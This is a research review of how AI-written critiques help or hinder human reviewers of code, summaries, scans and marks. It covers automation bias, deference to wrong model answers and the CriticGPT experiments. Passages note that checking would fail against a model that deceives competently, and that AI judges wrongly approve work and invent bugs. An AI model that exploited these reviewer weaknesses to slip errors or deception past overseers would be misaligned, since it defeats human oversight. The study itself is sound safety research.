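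If competing demands cause the loss, it should grow as the reviewer gets busier. But in the prescribing experiment by Lyell's team, the harm was no greater for long lists or interrupted work than for short lists. An interruption may be too brief to act like a second task, but the result is still a reason to doubt that workload explains the whole loss.

### A list that looks complete

A critique is also a list of things that can go wrong, and people may not notice what a list lacks. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), each with specific causes under it, and a seventh for "all other problems".

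The researchers asked students to think of 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays belonged under each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three of the six branches removed. A student who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The last column of the table shows how large that category should then have been, based on the full-tree group's estimates. The figures come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account that also covers a repeat of the experiment with car mechanics.

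| Who saw which tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students, first pruned tree | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students, second pruned tree | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics, full tree | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics, first pruned tree | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

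Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those branches attributed only 6 more of every 100 to "all other problems". They assigned most of the remaining 33 to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the gap as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. There were only 29 mechanics, so the difference is uncertain. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on the same effect, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still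 did not adjust fully.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely overall to fail to start. A reviewer might likewise think code is safer than it is because the critique brings fewer kinds of failure to mind.

People underestimated the gap even though everyone's instructions included a general warning that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and there was a separate line for recording it. Ending an AI review with a sentence saying that it may be incomplete would probably do little. Naming the kind of fault the critique omits should work better, because that restores the missing branch.

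Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three reasons for the effect. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and count it under one that is shown (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). Credibility is close to saved effort, since both depend on what people believe about the source. Availability doesn't depend on that belief, so an experimenter could separate it from saved effort by telling reviewers that the critique is a random sample of the known faults. Reviewers who had only been saving effort should then search everything, but those who can't think of the missing kinds of fault should still overlook them.

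However, the fault-tree result is weak evidence about reviewing, because the students estimated how often things go wrong and never had to find a fault. A reviewer who underestimates how much a critique misses might search less, but she might also search just as hard out of habit.

### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists call the tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality "satisfaction of search". Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist who finds an obvious mass in the left breast and misses a small cluster of calcium deposits in the right one. They also describe "satisfaction of report", in which the first finding comes from an earlier report or an AI system. Satisfaction of report is closer to what happens with a critique, because the reviewer already knows of a fault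 before she starts to look.

Conti and colleagues classify the influence of AI on both effects as theoretical, because there is little direct evidence from breast imaging. They also suggest that an AI system could instead reduce satisfaction of search if it flags a second finding or prompts the radiologist to review the whole image.

The prescribing experiment comes close to testing whether people miss errors because they stop searching early, since the false alert gave students a reason to stop. But students who trusted the system and never searched, to save effort, would have made the same mistake, so the result supports that explanation equally well.

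Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that a critique with no objections should do no harm, because it gives the reviewer no finding to be satisfied with. In the mammography experiment by Alberdi's team, though, the loss was largest for cancers on films with no marks at all. Stopping early can't account for that unless the readers had found something else on those films. The code-review experiment by Tufano's team gives another reason to doubt the explanation, because developers who started from the full list of planted issues still added others of their own.

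### Attention drawn to marked places

A mark on an image or a comment on a line of code draws people's attention to that spot, which leaves less time for the rest. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eye movements of 47 people without radiology training in two experiments. They searched for a letter T among Ls, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD May Result in Incomplete Image Observation* (2012), and in some blocks of trials they saw marks like those made by detection software.

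Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* reported that, with the marks, observers paid more attention to the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere. In the first experiment, Drew and colleagues also found a significant difference in how many of the unmarked targets observers never looked at. This matters because a count of misses doesn't distinguish targets that observers never looked at from those they looked at and dismissed.

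Eye movements still don't show why people looked where they did. Drew and colleagues conclude that the marks can "engender a sense of certainty that can lead to incomplete search", which sounds much like saved effort. False marks can help separate saved effort from the pull of the marks on attention. People should trust a tool less when it is often wrong, and so search more for themselves, but each false mark also gives them another place to look. In the experiment by Poller's team, the radiologist found fewer of the unmarked abnormalities when there were more false marks. This favours attention over saved effort, although the result comes from a single radiologist.

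Reviewers can also focus on one kind of error instead of one place. Conti and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. A critique that lists three security problems might similarly lead a programmer to read the code for security problems and miss a rounding mistake on a line she has read twice.

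People are also poor judges of how thoroughly they have searched. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes research in which people often looked at the same items repeatedly before they found a simple target. Some researchers argue that people keep no memory of the items they have ruled out, though the paper describes this claim as too strong. But if people's memory of a search is nearly that poor, a reviewer who feels sure she has read the whole change may be wrong.

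### Rarity

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The message matters* lists many laboratory experiments that found it, most of which asked people to look for a target among other objects. The paper also cites Evans and colleagues, who identified low prevalence as a cause of missed cancers among expert mammographers in a clinic. It cites estimates that between 20% and 40% of cancers go undetected at the first screening, though rarity is only one of the causes.

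A critique can produce this effect by pointing out the common errors and leaving only rare ones, though the effect does not require a machine. Suppose one code change in five contains an error. If the AI mentions 60% of these errors, 8 changes in 100 contain an unmentioned one. If it mentions 95%, only 1 in 100 does, which is about the rate of cancer in a screening programme.

A better critic can still be worth having. Suppose that reviewers accept every true objection, and that they find 40% of the unmentioned errors at the lower coverage but only 20% at the higher. The number of errors that both the AI and the reviewer miss falls from 4.8 per 100 changes to 0.8. It would have fallen to 0.6 if reviewers still found 40%, so the effect of rarity on detection removes only a small part of the gain. The reviewer does become less useful, because she now finds only one error that the AI missed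 in every 500 changes.

Rarity doesn't explain the losses in the mammography and prescribing experiments very well, because unmentioned errors were common in both. People may still have brought expectations from places where such errors are rare. The effect of rarity is probably more useful for predicting what will happen as critics improve.

### Seeing an error and letting it pass

Alberdi and colleagues add that a person may search as well as ever but need stronger evidence to act, which they call a raised diagnostic threshold. A radiologist reading alone might recall a woman for a moderately suspicious spot. With the tool, the same radiologist might see the spot, wait for the tool's marks, and dismiss it when the tool doesn't mark it.

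Readers have a sensible reason to recall fewer of the women the tool hasn't marked, because a screening programme can recall only a limited number and the tool's marks lead to some extra recalls. The mammography results are consistent with this, because readers with the tool recalled fewer healthy women as well as fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed. A reviewer who believes that a team will tolerate only five comments on a change might similarly drop one of her own to make room for the AI's.

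Eye tracking could distinguish a raised threshold from the other explanations, because a reader who has one would still look at the unmarked tumour for as long as an unaided reader does. Making her search more thoroughly would not help, because she has already seen the tumour and decided not to report it.

### What would happen if the critique changed?

The five explanations predict different effects for three changes to a critique. Developers could shorten the critique by cutting trivial comments while still mentioning as many serious errors, show it only after the reviewer has searched for errors alone, or add a list of what the AI did not check. For each explanation, the table gives the expected effect of each change on how many unmentioned errors the reviewer catches.

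| Explanation | Shorter critique | Critique shown after the reviewer's own search | Critique with a list of what the AI did not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Small gain, from less time spent on comments | Gain, unless she searches less because she knows the critique is coming | Gain in the parts listed |
| A list that looks complete | No gain | Gain, because she starts from her own ideas | Gain if the list is specific |
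| Stopping after the first find | No gain while one objection remains | Gain, because the AI's finds come later | Little gain |
| Attention drawn to marked places | Gain | Gain | Gain, because the list draws attention to the gaps |
| Rarity | No gain | Gain, because the common errors are still there when she searches | Little gain |

Delaying the critique should help under every explanation, so finding that it works would be little evidence about the cause. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, explains that marks shown from the start may change how a radiologist searches, whereas a delay lets her search as usual first. The delay would help a reviewer with a raised threshold less if she leaves her doubtful cases until the critique arrives. Alberdi and colleagues add that a more complicated procedure could worsen the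 search by increasing time pressure.

Shortening the critique is more informative, because only the attention account predicts a large gain from it. A list of the parts the AI didn't check would help to separate saved effort from stopping early. But it can't point reviewers to errors the AI looked for and missed. If the AI read the currency conversion but missed the rounding mistake, the conversion would not be on the list, and a reviewer who followed the list closely might be even less likely to look there.

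### Evidence from a written critique

The code-review experiment used a written AI critique. Tufano's team did not design it to separate these explanations, but the results offer some hints. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review took longer on average than those working by hand. The difference may be due to chance, but developers who were mainly saving effort should have taken less time. The result fits better with the idea that checking comments uses time people would otherwise spend searching. As a group, the developers with ChatGPT's reviews also commented on fewer distinct lines, as one would expect if the comments drew their attention to the same places.

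The evidence for the other explanations comes from other tasks. Saved effort was studied in people monitoring gauges, the list that looks complete in people estimating why cars fail, and the other three in people searching images. Code and prose differ from images in ways that could matter. A programmer can't take in a whole file at a glance, and she often has to follow one function into another to understand one of the critique's comments, which might lead her to code with errors the critique didn't mention.

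A fairly cheap experiment could narrow the possibilities by using a code editor to record which functions reviewers open and for how long. Suppose one function contains an error that the critique doesn't mention. If unaided reviewers open that function but reviewers with the critique rarely do, the critique group is missing the error because they aren't looking there. If both groups spend equally long on the function but only the unaided reviewers report the error, it is more likely that the critique group didn't recognise it or decided not to mention it.

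## Do reviewers accept machine judgments that are wrong?

People often accept a machine's judgment when it is wrong, though less readily than when it is right. In one experiment, people who questioned a language model reached the right answer on only 38% of the questions it had initially answered wrong. In another, teachers who saw a mark that was three points off corrected about half of the error or less. It is less clear how much of this happens because the judgment comes from a machine, since people also follow colleagues' wrong judgments.

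A wrong judgment gives the reviewer something to check, unlike an error the critique leaves out, but that doesn't always help. In Skitka's flight simulation, students obeyed about two thirds of the program's wrong instructions, even though a glance at the gauges would have shown the mistake. The problem is worse when the reviewer has nothing to check the answer against and doesn't know enough to judge it herself, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to deal with.

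### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation. The researchers chose questions that most people can't answer from their own knowledge, partly because their reanalysis of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues suggested that its participants had done well by relying on what they already knew.

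In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and stated how likely they thought each option was. They then questioned GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and gave a final answer. They could not search the web.

The researchers tested the model on every question beforehand, then gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them ways to detect its errors, such as restarting the conversation and asking about one fact at a time.

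Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, which is still significantly below the 75% that the model scored alone. Recchia and colleagues counted 72 cases in which a participant was right although the model's first answer was wrong, and the rest of this table follows from that count and the totals.

| Model's first answer | Questions | Participant's final answer right | Share |
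|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 | 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 72 | 38% |
| All | 768 | about 545 | 71% |

Someone who accepted all of the model's first answers would have got 576 questions right. The participants lost about 103 of those by rejecting right answers, and gained 72 by rejecting wrong ones. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, rejecting 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. But the model gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the participants lost more than they gained.

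Let q be the share of the model's answers that are right, v the share of its wrong answers that people reject, and u the share of its right answers that they reject. People do better than the model alone only if

(1 − q)·v > q·u

v has to be more than three times u when the model is right 75% of the time, and more than nineteen times u when it is right 95% of the time. For the participants, v was about twice u. A reviewer who is no more discerning than they were would therefore do more harm as the model improves, unless she also overrules it less often.

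The 38% is also lower than the 50% expected from guessing. The model's wrong answers probably made participants less accurate on these questions, although questions that mislead a model may mislead people too.

Even the count of 72 successes overstates what questioning achieved. Recchia and colleagues read all of those conversations and found that in 20 of them the model simply gave the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant already knew the answer, used an outside source, seemed to have recorded the opposite of what they meant, or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, about a fifth of the model's wrong answers, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that this method would fail with a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

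Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each option. These participants moved less towards the model's answer. Their average shift would have raised someone's confidence in that answer from 50% to 74%, compared with 83% for those who hadn't read the arguments. The participants who read the arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit.

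The arguments did seem to help where the model was wrong. Participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on those questions, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. If the two groups did equally well where the model was right, the overall difference of 4 points would come to about 16 points on the quarter of questions where it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges, which makes the result more credible, but their judges also did worse where the model was right.

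It isn't clear that the arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may just have made people more cautious about the model in general, because they reduced the shift towards its answer by an amount that did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants who were given the arguments also stated probabilities that were slightly further from the truth on average than those of the others. Caution helps when a quarter of the answers are wrong. If only one in twenty were wrong, a gain of 16 points on those questions would raise total accuracy by less than one point, and a little extra doubt about right answers could cancel it.

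### Twenty minutes of research per question

The participants in the first experiment had little time and no outside source to check the model against. So Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. For each question, they read a long answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching on the web without using AI. Half also received a list of AI-written research questions meant to help them check the answer.

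The lists didn't help. Freelancers with them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the first 67 people, those with the lists did slightly worse (72% against 74%), and that difference was statistically significant. It disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

One reason may be the quality of the lists, since experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help. In one example from the paper, the freelancer has to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differ in a single word. Two of the six research questions are about wording that both translations share. Checking that wording can't help anyone choose between them, but a freelancer who finds that it is correct may well take this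 as evidence that GPT-4's answer is right.

Something like this may also explain the experiment's most worrying result. On average, the freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, despite the bonus for right answers. They recorded their confidence before reading the answer, after reading it and again after their research. The research was still of some use, because it moved them further towards right answers than towards wrong ones.

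Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. This seems plausible, because a long answer with a wrong conclusion can still contain many true statements, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find plenty of support.

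However, the experiment doesn't show that seeing GPT-4's answer caused the misplaced confidence. People can misunderstand the law of evidence without seeing an AI's answer. To find the cause, the researchers would have to have other people do the same research without the answer, then compare how confident they and the freelancers became in the wrong option.

The researchers did recruit ten people who worked without any AI answer, and they averaged 73%, the same as the others. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, worse than nearly all of them. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved everyone's score towards the AI's 75%, helping weak participants and holding back strong ones. With only ten people, whom the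 researchers did not assign at random, this is weak evidence. Even with equal averages, the people who saw GPT-4's answers could have done worse on the 12 questions it got wrong and better on the other 36.

Recchia and colleagues add that a machine's judgment may sway a reviewer even if she hasn't seen it. If she knows that a model is usually right and can guess its judgment, she may lean towards that judgment from the start. Someone assessing whether a very capable model is telling the truth about its aims could be in this position.

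### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

Everyone in these two experiments knew the answers came from an AI, so the results can't show whether people would have trusted a human expert more or less. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it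 was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (677 teachers) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (662 teachers) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

A teacher who left the suggested mark unchanged would have an error of 3. When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the error 22% larger, a figure that applies only to harsh marks. It is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by a baseline error of 1.38. The adjustment comes from a regression that controls for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20, or about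 14%.

According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from Megalokonomou's university, the AI label made teachers substantially less likely to correct a harsh mark. The 22% describes the size of the error that remained, not the likelihood of a correction. That error could grow because more teachers left the mark alone or because they changed it by less. The effect is about a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

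When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but this result is imprecise, and its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of all the teachers together, the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh marks than for lenient ones, which is better evidence that the two cases differ.

The averages also show a larger difference, which has received less attention. Teachers corrected less of the error when the mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh, regardless of its supposed source. They may have deferred more to generous marks, or they may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

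### Does a harsh machine seem more competent?

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of ability, citing *Brilliant but cruel*, a 1983 study by the psychologist Amabile of how people perceive negative evaluators. To test this, they asked teachers to rate the source of the mark on ability, fairness, responsibility and other qualities, then estimated how much of the label's effect these ratings could account for. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

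The evidence for this explanation is weak. Teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so a teacher who had let a harsh mark stand might have rated the grader highly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

The sign of the estimate for perceived ability is also a problem. The estimate multiplies the label's effect on the rating by the rating's relation to the remaining error, and it was positive for harsh marks. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when the mark was harsh. If the AI label lowered the rating, a positive estimate means that teachers who rated the grader as more able left smaller errors, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. The adjustments for teachers' characteristics might resolve this, but the paper describes the AI's perceived ability as lower than a colleague's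 in one place and higher in another.

Megalokonomou was most surprised by the gap between teachers' opinions of AI and their behaviour. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, she said that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet deferred more to its harsh marks than to a colleague's.

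### The label and the earlier judgment

The grading experiment compares two sources of a suggested mark, but no teacher graded the exercise without one. It therefore can't show how far the suggestion itself pulled teachers away from the fair mark. Let E be the average error. The full effect of seeing an AI's mark is then

E(AI's mark) − E(no mark) = [E(colleague's mark) − E(no mark)] + [E(AI's mark) − E(colleague's mark)]

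The first bracket is the effect of seeing a colleague's mark. If teachers treat that mark as just another opinion, this effect is mostly anchoring. The second bracket is the effect of the AI label. For harsh marks, the label's effect is about 0.30, but the effect of seeing a colleague's mark is unknown.

Suppose teachers with no suggested mark would have an average error of 0.4, perhaps because some give partial credit for wrong answers. A colleague's mark would then add about 1.0 and the AI label another 0.3, so more than three quarters of the added error would come from seeing a mark at all. If the average error without a suggested mark were 1.2 instead, a colleague's mark would add less than 0.2, and the label would account for the larger part.

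A school that wants more accurate grades needs to know whether teachers are influenced more by the label "AI grader" or by seeing a suggested mark at all. Omitting the label could remove only the first effect, but hiding the suggested mark until the teacher has graded the exercise should reduce both. An experiment can measure both effects by asking for a judgment before and after the advice and varying the label at random. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used this design in *AI adoption by human experts* with 372 Danish doctors, who saw an equally accurate signal presented as either an AI's prediction or a dipstick test result.

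Results from other tasks don't suggest that people generally defer to anything with an AI label. In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, messages were no less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). In another experiment, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*).

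### Code labelled as AI-written

An AI label can also make people look more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were released, and the researchers had added some faults. In two of each participant's files, a label attributed certain passages to an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Other participants saw the same passages without the label, so any difference in how long people looked at them can't be due to the code.

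Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 seconds for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. The difference was negligible for very short passages. Yet 20 of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

The distance that the eyes jumped from one point to the next did not change. Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of careful line-by-line reading, and they conclude that the label made reviews longer but not more thorough. That may be too pessimistic, because in an earlier study they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more of its faults. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that the extra seconds could matter. They did not measure how many faults their own participants found, so we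 can't tell from this experiment whether the extra time helped.

The label's design may also explain some of the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the passage. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some of them went back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. A plain "AI-generated" label would have given them nothing to compare with the code, and might have had a smaller effect.

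The programmers' suspicion doesn't necessarily contradict the teachers' deference, because the labels meant different things. The programmers learned that an AI had written the work they were judging, whereas the teachers learned that an AI had already judged a student's work. A person can reasonably expect an AI to write strange code but add up marks correctly.

Both labels may soon appear together, as when one AI system writes a code change and another reviews it. The programmer approving the change might read it more slowly because an AI wrote it, or more quickly because an AI has checked it. Neither experiment shows which effect would be stronger.

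### Wrong objections and wrong approvals

A critique can object to something sound or approve something faulty. The harsh and lenient marks in the grading experiment roughly correspond to these two mistakes, respectively. But marks come without reasons, and the reasons in a written critique make one of the mistakes much easier to catch.

For example, the programmer reviewing the online shop's code reads that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. She can follow the input through the code, find the function that cleans it and dismiss the objection. If the critique instead contains the line "I found no arithmetic problems", she has to check all the arithmetic herself to test it, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her. Even if she trusts both equally, she will probably catch a false objection more often than a false assurance.

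If she can't settle whether an objection is right, the costs may lead her to accept it anyway. Suppose that making the change costs C, that leaving a real fault in place costs L, and that she thinks the objection has a probability p of being right. She should make the change if

p·L > C

If missing a real fault would be ten times as bad as making the change, a reviewer should act on any objection that has more than a 10% chance of being right. Most of the objections she accepts could then be wrong. An experimenter would count each wrong one as a commission error, although she has not given the AI more weight than it deserves. The developers in the experiment by Tufano's team kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, many of them minor, and may have reasoned this way.

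Other people also help catch false objections. Whoever wrote the code will probably complain about a pointless rewrite, just as a student will complain about an unfair mark. Nobody has the same reason to complain about a wrong approval, so it may go unnoticed until customers see the wrong price. But a reviewer who overrules an AI's objection leaves a record that she was warned. If she worries about blame, she may accept objections she would otherwise reject.

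AI systems don't wrongly accept and wrongly reject work equally often. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI models as judges of whether another AI system had completed a task on a computer. Overall, the judges wrongly accepted work about three times as often as they wrongly rejected it, and the strongest judges did so about twice as often. The ratio partly depends on how many of the tested tasks had succeeded. A model asked to list faults, rather than just pass or fail the work, may err in the other direction by inventing some.

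A company could easily overlook its AI reviewer's bias towards approval. Programmers dismiss some of the AI's comments, and a high dismissal rate at least suggests that it raises false objections. But a programmer who accepts a wrong approval leaves no dismissed comment to count. To find those cases, someone has to trace later faults back to changes the AI approved.

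## Do reviewers catch more with a critique than without one?

Reviewers often catch more with a critique. In two experiments at OpenAI, people who read a model's critique found more flaws in summaries and wrote more complete code reviews than people who worked without one. The critique had mentioned most of the additional errors they found. In the code experiment, their reviews were no more complete than the model's own, though they removed some of its false objections. Other experiments found that people with a critique miss more of the errors it doesn't mention. These findings are compatible, because a critique can help reviewers find more errors than it causes them to miss.

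### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. OpenAI published the paper five months before it released ChatGPT, so it is useful evidence of how people use critiques, but not of what current models can find. One story is about a quiet king who does all the work himself and is revealed at the end to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the objection was that the summary should have mentioned the video game.

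The researchers asked contractors to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight objections from the model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore. Contractors with the objections reported about 50% more flaws. When the model had also written the summary, contractors reported a flaw in 54% of cases without the objections and 78% with them. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but reports of major and critical flaws also rose. Contractors with the objections took longer only because they had more flaws to write down.

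Reviewers reported more flaws when they were given more objections. In an earlier test, contractors reported 0.74 flaws per summary when they worked alone, 1.06 with four objections and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in each case.

People who read a critique might report more flaws only because they accept false objections. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The writers later judged which of the reported flaws were real and whether anyone had found the planted one.

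| Misleading summaries | Without objections | With objections |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The standard error of each detection rate is about 5 points, so the 18-point gain is probably not due to chance. People didn't become much less accurate, but they reported more flaws in total, so the number of invalid reports rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

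The model had learned to criticise from the same pool of contractors. Saunders and colleagues describe the experiment as using a model to make these contractors more careful at their own task. The critique may therefore have worked largely as a reminder of what a careful colleague would have noticed. It is harder to say whether people can make equally good use of objections that no colleague would have thought of.

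### Bugs in code

OpenAI tried the same idea on code two years later, with a much stronger model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to produce critiques that contractors rated highly. They then compared reviews by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors whose review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

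The code came from ChatGPT and contained two kinds of bug. Contractors planted some, which they tried to make subtle, and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The others were natural errors by ChatGPT that an earlier contractor had spotted. Choosing bugs that an AI sometimes missed or that a person had found should have favoured the human reviewers over the critic.

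CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than unaided contractors. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, but also because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and some of the bugs were difficult. They add that it would surely be possible to find people who could beat the model.

For the natural bugs, other contractors rated the reviews without knowing who had written them. A review counted as complete if it included every clear and severe problem.

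| Who wrote the review | Completeness | Nitpicks and invented bugs | Preferred to an unaided contractor's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided contractor | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially higher | Most | 63% of the time |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | No higher than CriticGPT alone | In between | 60% of the time |

Contractors who used CriticGPT did much better than contractors who worked without it, but they didn't make CriticGPT's critiques more complete. The two preference rates are too close to show whether the contractors' work improved the critiques overall.

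The reviewers did remove false objections. A critic can also make fewer of these by raising fewer points, but then it misses more real bugs. McAleese and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the length of CriticGPT's critiques. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any setting tried, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs for the same level of completeness.

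The contractors did not remove all the false objections, though. Their reviews contained more nitpicks and invented bugs than those by unaided contractors, so the critique must have led them to accept some claims they would not have made themselves. Such claims can be hard to reject. In one published sample, CriticGPT criticises a short encryption program for its choice of library name and for skipping an authentication step. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of its comments is an invented bug, but they don't say which. A programmer who knows little about cryptography would have trouble telling.

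### Did people find anything the critic missed?

In both experiments, most of the gain seems to have come from errors that the critique mentioned. Aided contractors took most of the flaws they reported in the summaries straight from the model's list, and they edited only 15% of the objections they adopted. They adopted about as many flaws as unaided contractors found in total, and reported about one and a half times that number, so they must have written only about half as many of their own as unaided contractors did.

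That drop may not be a loss, because the model may have listed the flaws the contractors would have written. Aided contractors also reported slightly more valid flaws that Saunders and colleagues class as novel (0.24 per summary, against 0.18 for unaided contractors), but the difference is within the margin of error.

The detection rate for planted flaws alone can't show whether a critique stops people from finding the flaws it misses. Suppose that unaided people find 27% of the flaws the model mentions and 27% of those it misses, and that aided people accept 90% of its true objections. An aided detection rate of 45% would then fit a model that mentions 29% of the flaws and doesn't hinder the search for the rest, but it would also fit a model that mentions half of the flaws and stops people from finding any others. Saunders and colleagues have published the planted flaws, the objections each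 contractor saw and the flaws each reported, so somebody could check which case is closer to the truth.

In the code experiment, contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but added their own less often. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so they either found few of the bugs it had missed or deleted about as many true comments as they added. Some contractors might have found more of the missed bugs if they had started without its comments, but the totals can't show how many.

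In the experiment by Tufano's team, reviewers who had the critique didn't catch more issues in total than those who didn't. One likely reason is that ChatGPT identified fewer of the planted issues than developers found by hand, whereas CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors it was helping. A critic that finds fewer issues than its reviewer can only help much if it finds ones the reviewer would miss.

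### Better lists, but not always better judgments

A reviewer usually has to decide something, such as whether to approve a change or which of two answers is better. The evidence that critiques improve these decisions is weaker.

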